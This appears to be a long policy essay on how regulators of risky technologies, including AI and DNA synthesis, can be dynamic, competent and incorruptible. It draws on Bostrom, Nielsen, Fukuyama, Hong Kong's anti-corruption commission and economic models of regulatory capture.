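# Dynamic, Competent and Incorruptible Institutions for Managing Technological Risk

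## What the three qualities mean and why they can conflict

Governments control dangerous technologies mostly through specialised public bodies. One agency decides whether a new medicine can be sold, another certifies aircraft, another licenses nuclear reactors, and in recent years several governments have set up offices to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A typical regulator writes detailed rules under powers from a legislature, checks whether firms obey them, and can fine a firm or stop a product. Some regulators have kept up with a fast-moving industry for decades, while others missed faults that engineers inside the industry already knew about. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have tried to explain the difference in research on regulation, corruption and state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

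Many people who write about technological danger want the institutions that manage it to be dynamic, competent and incorruptible, though they use different words for these qualities. The mathematician John von Neumann expressed a similar idea in 1955, when he asked whether humanity could survive technology. He answered that one could name in advance only the human qualities the task would require, and he listed patience, flexibility and intelligence. Later writers want much the same qualities in institutions.

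### Who asks for such institutions, and why

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most extreme demand in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No such method exists, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

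Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably settles the most serious disputes between states. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. General protection would require extremely reliable preventive policing within states and strong global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does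 not say whether the world should, on balance, build these policing and governance powers.

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that societies supply some kinds of safety much better than others. When the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered a series of crashes, its sales collapsed and rival manufacturers studied what had gone wrong. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, in which harm appears, somebody notices, and practice changes. The loop works well in markets when the customer bears the harm at once and can see it. When the harm is slow, spread thinly or hard to measure, as with asbestos or leaded fuel, a treaty or a public agency has to close the loop. Nielsen concludes that the world badly needs institutions that do this better.

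The third demand comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Google DeepMind is one of the companies whose models the proposed standards body would test.

Nielsen and Bostrom set very different standards. Nielsen's safety loop tolerates early failures because people learn from them. For example, passengers died in Comet airliners before jet travel became safe. Bostrom is worried about cases in which even one failure would be too many, and he says the control he describes has no historical precedent. Evidence about ordinary regulators can show whether an institution can learn and improve, but it is much less useful for judging whether any institution could be close to perfect from its first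 day.

### Dynamic

An institution is dynamic if its rules and tests change soon enough after the technology changes or new evidence arrives. The natural measure is the time between the first good sign that a rule no longer fits and a revised rule taking effect. For AI, Hassabis suggests that testers revise their evaluations perhaps quarterly at first and retire the outdated ones. One weakness of this measure is that it counts bad revisions along with good ones. Another is that the regulator and the industry often disagree about when the first good sign appeared.

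The "pacing problem", the subject of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules and agencies that govern it. This happens partly because lawmakers write rules for existing technology, so a new design either falls outside the wording or faces requirements that make no sense for it. Procedure also causes delay. A legislature has to find time, an agency has to consult and give reasons, and a court may then take years over a challenge, while the firm can release another version in the meantime.

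DNA synthesis is a current example. Customers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Nielsen reports that companies doing roughly 80 per cent of this work belong to a consortium whose members voluntarily screen orders against a list of known pathogens. The screening looks for close matches, and a determined customer can evade it fairly easily. Nielsen thinks no single algorithm will fix this because attackers adapt, so security depends on whether defenders learn faster than attackers.

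Some people doubt that faster rule-making is the answer. A text from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, acknowledges that innovation can feel overwhelming and that virtually every major regulatory agency is struggling with it. But it argues that insisting something must be done is much easier than devising a policy that works without greatly hindering useful innovation. This is a fair warning against judging any institution on speed alone.

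Agencies that could act instantly would have no pacing problem, but they would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do, however quickly they can act. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

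Nielsen's account of refrigerants shows both halves of the dilemma and one way out. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which removed the immediate danger, but it took decades to understand that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. By then a whole industry relied on them. Governments still agreed to phase them out, and it helped a great deal that DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and stood to profit from selling them. This preparation made late change manageable, and planned adaptation applies the same idea to regulation by scheduling, in the rule itself, a review and the gathering of evidence for it.

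Bostrom's version of the dilemma is harsher. International agreement takes time because states must hear the case, negotiate, work out details and set up the institutions, and holdouts can delay all of this for decades. The time between a danger becoming obvious and protection being needed may be shorter than that. Protection may even be needed before the danger is obvious. In that case, some institutions would have to exist before anyone could prove they were needed, and it would be hard to persuade legislatures to create them.

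Institutions can also become hard to change. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) makes this point about new bodies for governing AI, where early choices about purpose and membership limit what later governments can do. A country that rushes to set up a regulator to avoid the pacing problem may end up with one designed for the wrong technology.

### Competent

A competent regulator can understand, test and judge the technology it oversees, using its own staff or outside experts whose work it can check. If it hires a consultant whose work it cannot evaluate, it still depends on somebody else's judgement.

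The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, complains that scholars have measured the limits on governments, such as elections and courts, far more carefully than governments' ability to get things done. He considers four ways of judging that ability: by an agency's procedures, capacity, results, and autonomy, meaning how free its officials are to use their own judgement.

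Fukuyama argues against judging the quality of government by its results, because outcomes depend on society as well as on the state. The Coleman Report, an American study of the 1960s, found that family and friends shaped pupils' achievement much more than what the public sector put into schools. *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality* (Holt and Manning, 2014) contrasts his position with that of Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge governments by what they achieve. Fukuyama seems to have the better case for rare disasters. Ten years without a reactor accident may be due to good inspectors, careful operators or luck, and the accident record alone isn't enough to determine which.

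Procedures help up to a point. The sociologist Max Weber's classic description of modern bureaucracy includes recruitment by technical qualification, fixed salaries and a clear hierarchy. Fukuyama would keep recruitment on merit as a test, but he notes that hiring people on merit does not ensure that their skills stay current. This gap matters a great deal for technology.

Capacity consists of a state's resources and the professional level of its staff. Researchers often measure it by tax collection, since every state must tax and good data exist, but this mixes up what a state can do with what it chooses to do. The United States, for example, can raise far more tax than it does in peacetime, as it showed during the two world wars. The training of officials is a more useful measure of a single agency's capacity. Fukuyama writes that central banks in developing countries were far better run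 in the early twenty-first century than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because they employed more professional staff. He also wants separate figures for each agency, because national averages hide good agencies inside weak states. Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor produced such figures for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil.

In Fukuyama's sense, an agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general orders. A legislature that tells officials to buy an advanced fighter aircraft leaves them room to choose well, but they have less room if it also requires the contractors to create jobs in particular districts. Orders can also contradict one another. Fukuyama thinks Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could be profitable and efficient if Congress did not also require it to serve little-used rural routes.

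Fukuyama's scheme drew mostly critical replies from other scholars. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), a common complaint was that he concentrates on governments and ignores governance by private actors. The complaint has some force here, because private laboratories, auditors and industry bodies do much of the checking in technical fields. Even an agency's excellent staff may know little about a product if they never see the tests.

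### Incorruptible

An institution can fail to be incorruptible in different ways, and each needs its own test. Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, as when an inspector takes money to pass a faulty valve. Researchers usually measure it by asking experts how common it is. Fukuyama points out that the surveys he knows of cannot distinguish a bribe that adds 10 per cent to the cost of a service from one that adds 50 per cent. They also do not separate bribery from clientelism, in which a politician hands out jobs or favours and owes supporters something in return. Prosecutions and audits give firmer evidence, but only about people who were caught.

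Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steadily diverts regulation from the public interest towards its own. This can happen without anyone breaking the law, and economists have modelled it as an ordinary exchange in which politicians supply favourable rules and industries provide votes and money in return. Showing that an agency has been captured requires establishing what the public interest required, that the agency departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry's efforts caused the departure. Each step is open to dispute. An agency may side with a firm because the firm is right or because its officials hope to work there, and the published decision can look the same in both cases.

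Political interference occurs when elected leaders sway a regulator's decisions for reasons outside its legal task. Fukuyama suggests a simple indicator, the ratio of political appointees to career posts, but concedes that it covers only staffing. A minister can also cripple an agency with contradictory instructions. Interference has to be judged against the agency's legal task because elected governments are entitled to change that task. The problem arises when a minister pressures the agency over a particular decision without changing the law.

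Fukuyama uses "autonomy" to mean independence from politicians, and his framework has no measure of capture by industry. An agency that receives few orders from politicians may still take its views from the firms it inspects. Fukuyama does cite the sociologist Peter Evans, whose phrase "embedded autonomy" describes officials whom the state shields from certain social pressures but who remain answerable to society for their larger goals. That comes closer to what a regulator of dangerous technology needs, but it describes the aim without providing a way to test whether an agency has met it.

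### How the qualities pull against each other

A regulator that needs skilled people quickly will usually find them in the industry it regulates. When a field is only a few years old, nearly everyone who understands it works for the firms or recently did. Fukuyama doubts that barring talented outsiders from temporary service would improve American government, and he is surely right about technical posts. But these recruits may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or plan to go back. Industry funding raises the same problem. Hassabis expects most of his standards body's money to come from industry, so that it can attract first-rate specialists and pay for computing. He also expects the AI companies being tested to help develop the tests at first, until the body can write its own tests that the companies have not seen.

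Expertise can be dangerous even where no company is involved. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. The FBI said in 2008 that it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen observes that the government had trained and employed him, and given him access to anthrax, to protect the public from such attacks.

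Strict procedures make favours harder to grant, but they also slow down everything else. Open tenders, public comment periods and second signatures each give someone a chance to notice a corrupt decision, but each takes weeks or months. Fukuyama writes that India is known for both heavy corruption and excessive red tape. He recommends much stricter rules for the agency that auctions radio spectrum, where there was a scandal, but fewer conflicting orders for the water authority in Hyderabad.

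A fixed term and a secure budget protect a regulator from politics. They let her refuse a minister who wants a favour for a friendly company, but they also let her ignore a minister who correctly tells her that the agency is failing. Fukuyama's examples of too much independence are the armed forces of Germany before the First World War and of Japan before the Second, which were highly capable but took over foreign policy from political leaders.

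### How much independence is too much

Fukuyama draws the general relationship between autonomy and performance as an upside-down U. An agency with no autonomy must follow detailed orders and cannot use its judgement, so its work is poor. As autonomy grows, performance improves, because officials can experiment and respond to what they find. Past some point performance falls again, because the agency starts choosing its own goals.

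How much autonomy an agency should have depends on its capacity. If it is full of unqualified, self-dealing appointees, it should have tight rules. If well-trained professionals staff it, the same rules mostly get in their way. Fukuyama uses this to explain why development agencies tell poor countries to restrict officials' discretion while reformers in rich countries often want to extend it. In his sketch, the bureaucracies of Nigeria and China need less autonomy and that of the United States needs more, though China's should end up with much more than Nigeria's because its capacity is higher.

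He offers this as a conjecture. The curves are based on examples, and no one has fitted them to data, partly because no one has a good measure of autonomy, the horizontal axis. The idea is still useful because it suggests that the conflicts between the qualities are not fixed. A more competent staff can work under fewer rules, and so can move faster without leading to more abuse. But capacity takes a long time to build, so a government facing a new technology may have to choose how much freedom to give the agency it already has.

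An agency's decline becomes more worrying as its powers grow. Bostrom concedes that a world authority able to overrule any state would be a single point of failure. If a special interest or a destructive ideology captured it, no rival government would remain to show that things could be done better. It might also ossify, or drift away from the public interest, because it would be so distant from the people it governed. He writes that a surveillance system that a government builds in advance and keeps on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to activate it.

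Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion from the much smaller case of DNA screening. A list of the most dangerous pathogens would help an attacker at least as much as it helps a screener. Companies' records of past orders reveal their customers' research plans. He calls any body that watches for danger "a locus of extreme power" and regards broad surveillance as a last resort.

Bostrom and Nielsen both look for ways to divide the power. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and in which officials see only the information they need. Nielsen wants institutions to have an incentive to check one another. He describes a collaboration called SecureDNA, whose prototype screens encrypted orders without revealing to the central screening service what a customer is making. Another proposal is to keep encrypted records that only an outside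 authority could unlock, for instance after an outbreak, much as a court issues a search warrant. These ideas are promising for a narrow task, but Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether anything similar would restrain a powerful regulator in practice.

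## How governments get competent and honest officials

Fukuyama argues that a capable agency can safely work under fewer rules, but a government still has to find capable and honest people to staff it. Reformers studying how to do this usually start with Hong Kong, where the police force was notoriously corrupt in the early 1970s. Hong Kong later became one of the less corrupt places in the world to do business, and much of the credit usually goes to the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which the British colonial government founded in 1974.

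### Hong Kong takes corruption cases away from the police

*Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) describes how ordinary bribery had become in Hong Kong. Residents compared it to a bus, which a person could board or run beside but should never try to stop. The main weakness was enforcement rather than the law. A 1971 ordinance required civil servants to explain wealth beyond their official pay, and prosecutors no longer had to connect a gift to a particular favour. But the police enforced the ordinance, and they were among the worst offenders.

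Peter Godber, the deputy police commander in Kowloon, had bank deposits worth about five times his total government pay over 20 years. In June 1973 the police gave him a week to account for his money. They did not yet have enough evidence to arrest him, according to the ICAC's *Godber's Downfall*. Before the week ended, he used his police airport pass to avoid immigration control and left for England.

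Students led large demonstrations. A senior judge, Alastair Blair-Kerr, held an inquiry and concluded that the police should lose their anti-corruption powers. The ICAC opened in February 1974, outside the civil service, under a commissioner who answered directly to the governor. *It takes a whole society* (Johnston, 2022) argues that the ICAC needed to bring Godber to justice before anyone would believe in it. The ICAC had him extradited in early 1975, and he went to prison for four years.

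The ICAC has three departments. Investigators in the Operations Department can search, arrest and detain suspects, and pursue other crimes they come across. Staff of the Corruption Prevention Department study other agencies' procedures for steps where an official could demand a bribe, and recommend changes. The Community Relations Department tries to make the public less tolerant of corruption. It has used school lessons, television dramas and neighbourhood clubs, and it set out to persuade people that "tea money", a customary tip for a favour, was a bribe. Every corruption prosecution needed the Attorney-General's consent, so the ICAC could not take cases to court on its own.

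Nearly half of the early investigations concerned the police. Officers felt singled out, and they resented long delays and early-morning arrests, according to a British government paper, *Corruption in Hong Kong*. In October 1977 the ICAC arrested about 140 of them, Hong Kong Memory's *The anti-corruption movement in Hong Kong* reports. Violent clashes followed, and a mob stormed the commission's headquarters and brawled with its staff, the journalist Ed Peters writes in *The ICAC*. The governor, Murray MacLehose, seriously considered calling out British troops, according to the South China Morning Post.

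On 5 November he announced a partial amnesty instead. The ICAC could no longer investigate offences from before 1 January 1977, with three exceptions listed in a confidential note by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Corruption in Hong Kong* (1978): cases already under investigation, suspects who had left the territory, and any offence the governor considered especially "heinous". The ICAC later wrote, in *Mistaken views and Prone to corruption*, that the amnesty shook public confidence. The government had given up the power to pursue many past offences, but it could still pursue any officer who took a bribe after the amnesty.

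### Did bribery fall?

A further FCO (1978) note reports impressive early enforcement figures: more than 260 prosecutions arising from the police investigations, and over 130 convicted officers. It also claims that the ICAC had eliminated all organised corruption from the force by autumn 1977. The other British paper makes a weaker and more believable claim, that the commissioner had told the governor his staff had identified all the major syndicates and begun to act against them.

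In the ICAC's own opinion surveys, the share of people who thought corruption very common fell from 84 per cent in 1977 to about 25 per cent in 2020. The ICAC (2026) reports that 98.7 per cent of respondents in its latest survey had not come across corruption in the past year.

Complaints are harder to interpret, since a rise can mean either more bribery or more trust in the agency. The ICAC received 3,189 reports in 1974 but only 1,700 in 1977 and 1,234 in 1978. The amnesty of November 1977, to which Johnston attributes the drop, cannot explain all of it, because reports must already have been running well below the 1974 rate by then. The proportion of people who give their names is a better sign of trust, because people rarely sign a complaint against a policeman if they fear retaliation. Before 1974 about two-thirds of complaints were anonymous, and by 1980 fewer than a third were.

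This evidence makes it very likely that bribery fell a lot, but nobody can say how much of the fall the ICAC caused. No corruption index covers the years before 1974. The 1971 law was still new, incomes were rising fast, and an older generation of officials was retiring, all of which could also have reduced bribery. The strongest evidence that the ICAC contributed is the timing of the attack on the police syndicates, which had survived for years while the police investigated themselves.

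Many governments have copied the model, but Johnston judges the agencies' collective record to be indifferent at best. He thinks most of them lack public support. Agencies need that support because they depend largely on people reporting corruption. In one survey, residents of a mainland Chinese city disapproved of corruption about as much as people in Hong Kong did, but only 32 per cent were willing to report it, compared with about 70 per cent in Hong Kong.

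Hong Kong's position is less secure than it was. Its score on the World Bank's measure of corruption control, which runs from −2.5 to +2.5, fell from 1.96 in 2010 to about 1.65 in 2020. In 2016 the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) dismissed a senior investigator, Rebecca Li, for alleged underperformance. It then postponed its annual staff dinner because so many of her colleagues planned to boycott it. The commissioner now reports to the territory's chief executive, and the ICAC's separation from the police does not protect it from political interference.

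### Hiring on merit

The ICAC worked mainly by catching dishonest officials and deterring others. A government can also try to select better officials, and the usual proposal is to hire by examination or qualification instead of personal connection.

*Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (Rauch and Evans, 1999; journal version 2000) tested whether merit-based recruitment was associated with less corruption and red tape in 35 countries. Rauch and Evans asked 126 experts how each country's main economic agencies had recruited, promoted and paid their senior staff between 1970 and 1990. They combined the share of senior officials who had entered by examination with the share of the others who had degrees into a merit index, and compared it with ratings of corruption and red tape that commercial firms sell to international investors.

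Rauch and Evans found that, after allowing for national income, a country one standard deviation higher on merit hiring had a corruption rating about a third of a standard deviation better. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a country and the average. For bureaucratic quality and delays, the difference was about half a standard deviation. Promotion from within and stable careers had slightly weaker effects, which were no longer statistically significant once merit hiring was included. The effect of pay was unclear, and the evidence for it was weakest on corruption, where one might most expect to find it. Rauch and Evans found significant results for only three of their five ratings, and describe the effects as neither very large nor trivial.

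In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) combined merit hiring and rewarding careers into a single scale. After they allowed for initial income and schooling, a country one standard deviation higher on the scale had economic growth about 0.6 standard deviations higher over the 20 years. The figure fell to about 0.25 once they added a control for the four East Asian "tigers", so more than half of the association came from the contrast between those four economies and the rest. More encouragingly, countries' scores had almost no correlation with their initial income, so poor countries could evidently build this kind of civil service.

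Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell (2012) used a survey of 520 experts on 52 countries and linked merit hiring, but not higher pay, to lower corruption. They argue that a politician depends on voters and a party, while an official hired on merit depends on professional reputation, so each has less to gain from covering up for the other. When an official owes the job to the politician, their interests coincide and neither has much reason to report the other.

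None of these country comparisons can establish that merit hiring causes honesty. Evans and Rauch themselves point out that the people who rate countries for investors know which economies are booming and may score them generously. Rauch and Evans answer the objection that causation might run the other way by noting that most of the hiring systems were older than the ratings. This is a reasonable answer, but a government determined to stop bribery might introduce examinations and also prosecute offenders, and the effect of the prosecutions would then look like an effect of the examinations.

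Guo Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2018) has a much better design for causal claims. Xu studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. For much of that time the minister in London chose them at his discretion, and ministers changed often, so the same governor could have a personal connection to the minister one year and none the next. Xu could therefore compare each governor with himself, which removes fixed differences in talent and background. Governors got better-paid colonies when they were connected to the minister, and while connected they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. The gaps in both pay and performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930. These outcomes measure performance and favouritism directly and bribery only indirectly, but they are good evidence that patronage itself does damage.

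### What higher pay can do

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) tested how pay affects recruitment when Mexico's government was hiring community development officers for some of its poorest municipalities. Recruitment sites advertised a wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month, assigned at random. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher scores on intelligence tests and better previous earnings, who were no less inclined towards public service. It also led a larger share of the people offered jobs to accept them. Because the wages were assigned at random, the experiment is evidence that higher pay affects who applies for government jobs and who takes them. It did not measure whether the recruits later took bribes.

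The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler gave the standard argument that pay does affect bribery. Suppose an official earns *w*, would earn *v* elsewhere if dismissed, and faces a probability *p* of being caught, in which case the bribe is lost as well. The smallest bribe worth taking is then

*b* = (*w* − *v*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If dismissal would cost an official 9,000 dollars and she has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, she gains on average from taking any bribe above 1,000 dollars. At a 50 per cent chance, the bribe must exceed 9,000 dollars. If nobody is ever caught, no salary is high enough to deter bribery. A governor of Hong Kong understood this by 1868, when he opposed a police pay rise because officers would probably take both the money and the bribes.

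Bris and colleagues tested the idea with Hong Kong's records on 90 government departments over 46 years. A 10 per cent rise in a department's average pay was followed one to three years later by 2 per cent fewer prosecutions, 10 to 18 per cent fewer convictions, and a 4 to 5 per cent fall in the total value of bribes. As the formula would predict, the relationship broke down around the 1997 handover to China, when people were unsure whether enforcement would last.

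The study by Bris and colleagues is an unpublished draft, and nobody assigned the pay rises at random, so a department that raised pay may have been improving in other ways. Bris and colleagues also acknowledge that some earlier studies of real salaries found less corruption where pay is higher, some found more, and many found no relationship. Enforcement varies greatly between places, which could explain the disagreement if enforcement determines whether pay affects corruption. There is good evidence that raising pay attracts better applicants, but a government that wants to reduce bribery should first make sure that somebody is investigating it.

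### When safeguards stop good officials from working

Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thinks the American government has the opposite problem from colonial Hong Kong. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka 2024), she argues that sensible laws turn into rigid instructions as they pass down a hierarchy, because each level adds more specific guidance and has more to fear from an error than from a delay.

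Pahlka's example is a federal law on computer security, which gives software teams about 300 protective measures to choose from. A competent team should pick the ones that fit its system and then test them. But several layers of managers have to approve the launch, and a single refusal can block it. Most of these managers cannot judge the team's choices, and a compliance officer will take the blame if an omitted measure later turns out to matter. So the team implements all 300, although the law, as Pahlka reads it, never required this. Doing so can add months or even years, and it leaves less time for testing.

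Hiring has followed the same pattern. Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883 to replace patronage with selection on merit. In 2017 a young researcher called Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied to work there. A personnel officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé rejected him. Cable was advised to sell computers at an electronics shop for a few years and try again. Senior officials had to intervene repeatedly to get him through a hiring process that was meant to prevent favouritism.

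These stories show convincingly how the mechanism works, but not how common it is. They also leave out the harm that the rules prevent. A qualified candidate whom the rules shut out may complain, but no one hears about a minister's unqualified relative who didn't apply because there was an examination.

Rauch and Evans give a good reason to keep some crude procedures. Anyone can check whether a recruit passed an examination, but it is much harder to check whether a manager used good judgement. A rule requiring examinations can therefore work even where political leaders are corrupt or have no interest in supervising. There is also a case for public consultation, which lets people who will be burdened by a decision point out mistakes before it takes effect, and leaves a record that a court can examine. But Pahlka cites an official estimate that making a federal rule with public comment takes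 four years on average, by which time any AI system under discussion would be long out of date.

Pahlka says that loosening the safeguards too far would be neither practical nor desirable. She argues that the rules become rigid because the people applying them cannot judge the work. The US Digital Service, a unit that brought technologists into government, and the federal personnel office tried a hiring process in which specialists assessed the candidates. Jobs were still filled by open competition, and managers were happier with the people they got. This seems a better reform than letting managers hire whomever they like, since Xu's evidence on governors shows the harm that unchecked discretion over appointments can do.

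### Losing and rebuilding technical staff

The American government has since broken up part of this expertise. In January 2025 President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting campaign, and in March the General Services Administration closed 18F, another team that built software for federal agencies. In December the personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which would recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Short terms bring in current skills, but Evans and Rauch associate good administration with long careers, and many recruits will expect to return to industry.

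Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, sees the mass federal layoffs as a chance for state governments to hire experienced people. She reports that the Digital Service and a similar team at the federal consumer finance agency recruited technologists for less than half of what private firms spend on recruitment. John Nay and Troy Paredes also call for more in-house engineers in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*. Both work for an AI company, Norm Ai. They expect regulators with more technical knowledge to be more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI, though regulators might equally use that knowledge to refuse.

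California has already shown how a law can fail without such staff. In 2023 its legislature ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that help state agencies make decisions. Officials polled the agencies by email twice and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh points out that the state's unemployment insurance programme was using a commercial algorithm to score applications for likely fraud. Its omission is hard to justify, though some of her other examples, such as a chatbot for students seeking financial aid, are less obviously high-risk.

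## How regulators come to serve the industries they oversee

A regulator can employ able people who never take a bribe and still favour the industry it oversees. The best-known explanation is Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulated to protect the public, and they condemned the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Stigler replied that they might as well condemn a grocery chain for selling groceries. His idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

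### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Stigler began with what an industry might want from the state. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, so industries with enough political power try to keep competitors out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. An industry may also ask the state to fix prices or to hold back a substitute, as butter producers did with margarine.

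Stigler then asked why voters put up with this. He put the cost of oil import quotas to American consumers at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 a person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but refiners had strong reason to fight for the quotas. Voters also have to choose between candidates who take positions on hundreds of subjects, so a congressman loses few votes by supporting the quotas but makes determined enemies by opposing them. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces part of this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain.

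Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. He examined American states' limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so that trucks competed with them less), and where roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road safety is a hard way to explain that difference. But when Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations had obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first of which is overclaiming.

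Stigler thought there were limits to what industries could get from regulation. Politicians spread favours around, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Official procedure is slow and expensive. Outsiders can also influence decisions, which is why railways had trouble closing unprofitable lines.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned this into a general result in 1976. Suppose an official sets a price *p* and wants as much political support, *M*, as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and producers give more as their profit, π, rises. The official's best price satisfies

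π′(*p*) = −*M*ₚ / *M*π,

where *M*ₚ is the support lost through a slightly higher price (a negative number) and *M*π is the support gained through slightly higher profit. The right-hand side is positive, so profit would still be rising if the price went up a little more. The official has therefore stopped short of the price a monopolist would choose. At the monopoly price, a small cut costs producers almost nothing, but consumers notice it, so an official who needs any support from consumers will make the cut. On this account producers usually do better than they would under competition, and worse than they would if they wrote the rules themselves.

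### The price of an official's silence

The official in Peltzman's model sets prices publicly, but in technical fields the public often depends on an official to report what she has found, and a firm may gain a great deal if she keeps quiet. Laffont and Tirole modelled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, published as an article in 1991).

In the model, Congress pays a monopoly to produce something but does not know whether the firm's costs are low or high. An agency investigates and sometimes finds out. If it finds proof that costs are low, it can give Congress the proof, and Congress will then pay the firm no more than necessary. The agency can also hide the proof and claim that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. If it hides the proof, the firm keeps an extra gain, *G*.

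The firm is willing to spend up to *G* on that silence, but covert payment is wasteful. A bribe could send both sides to prison, and an official would usually rather have money than the dinners or vague job prospects that a firm can offer more safely. Suppose the firm has to spend 1 + *k* dollars to give the official something she values at one dollar. The most it can offer is then worth *G*/(1 + *k*) to her, and Congress can keep her honest by making sure that telling the truth is worth at least that much.

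If *G* is $100 million and *k* is 3, honesty has to be worth $25 million to the official. There are three ways to close the gap:

| Change | *G* | *k* | What honesty must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: raise the reward or penalty to match | $100 million | 3 | $25 million |
| Make covert payment harder | $100 million | 9 | $10 million |
| Shrink what silence is worth to the firm | $20 million | 3 | $5 million |

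In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress offers a reward. A penalty could serve the same purpose, but, like dismissal in Becker and Stigler's formula, it deters only if detection is likely enough, and few officials could pay $25 million. The threat of prison helps, but for large decisions a government will probably need the other two remedies as well.

Gift bans and limits on later employment make covert payment harder. Laffont and Tirole emphasise a less obvious response, which is to shrink *G*, the firm's gain from concealment. Congress can reimburse more of a high-cost firm's expenses and reward it less for cutting them, so that a low-cost firm gains less by posing as a high-cost one. However, high-cost firms then make less effort to save money, and customers pay more. A safety regulator might get a similar effect by basing approval on several independent tests, so that a firm gains less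 from hiding any one result.

In the model's solution, nobody pays a bribe because Congress has ensured that no bribe is worthwhile. The public still loses out through the rewards and weaker incentives that this requires. An agency without scandals may therefore still serve the public poorly if preventing them has made its rules clumsy.

Laffont and Tirole also found that rival lobbies, such as industry and campaigners, do not necessarily cancel each other out. In one example, a factory pollutes its neighbourhood and the neighbours want it to produce less. In the model, a high-cost factory produces less when Congress does not know its costs. The neighbours therefore gain if the agency hides a finding that costs are high, while the firm gains if the agency hides a finding that they are low. Giving the neighbours more power makes Congress raise output when it does not know the costs, which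 increases the low-cost firm's profit. This result assumes that the factory has to keep running, and it may reverse if Congress can close it.

The model assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. It also assumes that the official has proof. An official who only suspects that a new technology is unsafe can talk herself out of the suspicion, and a reward for handing over evidence won't prevent this.

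### Patent examiners and their future employers

According to Laffont and Tirole, outright bribes are uncommon in American regulation, but hopes of a later job in the regulated industry are widespread. They quote a former assistant secretary of defence, who thought an officer too strict with contractors might hurt his chances of working for them later. This influence is hard to measure because researchers rarely see both an official's individual decisions and her later employer.

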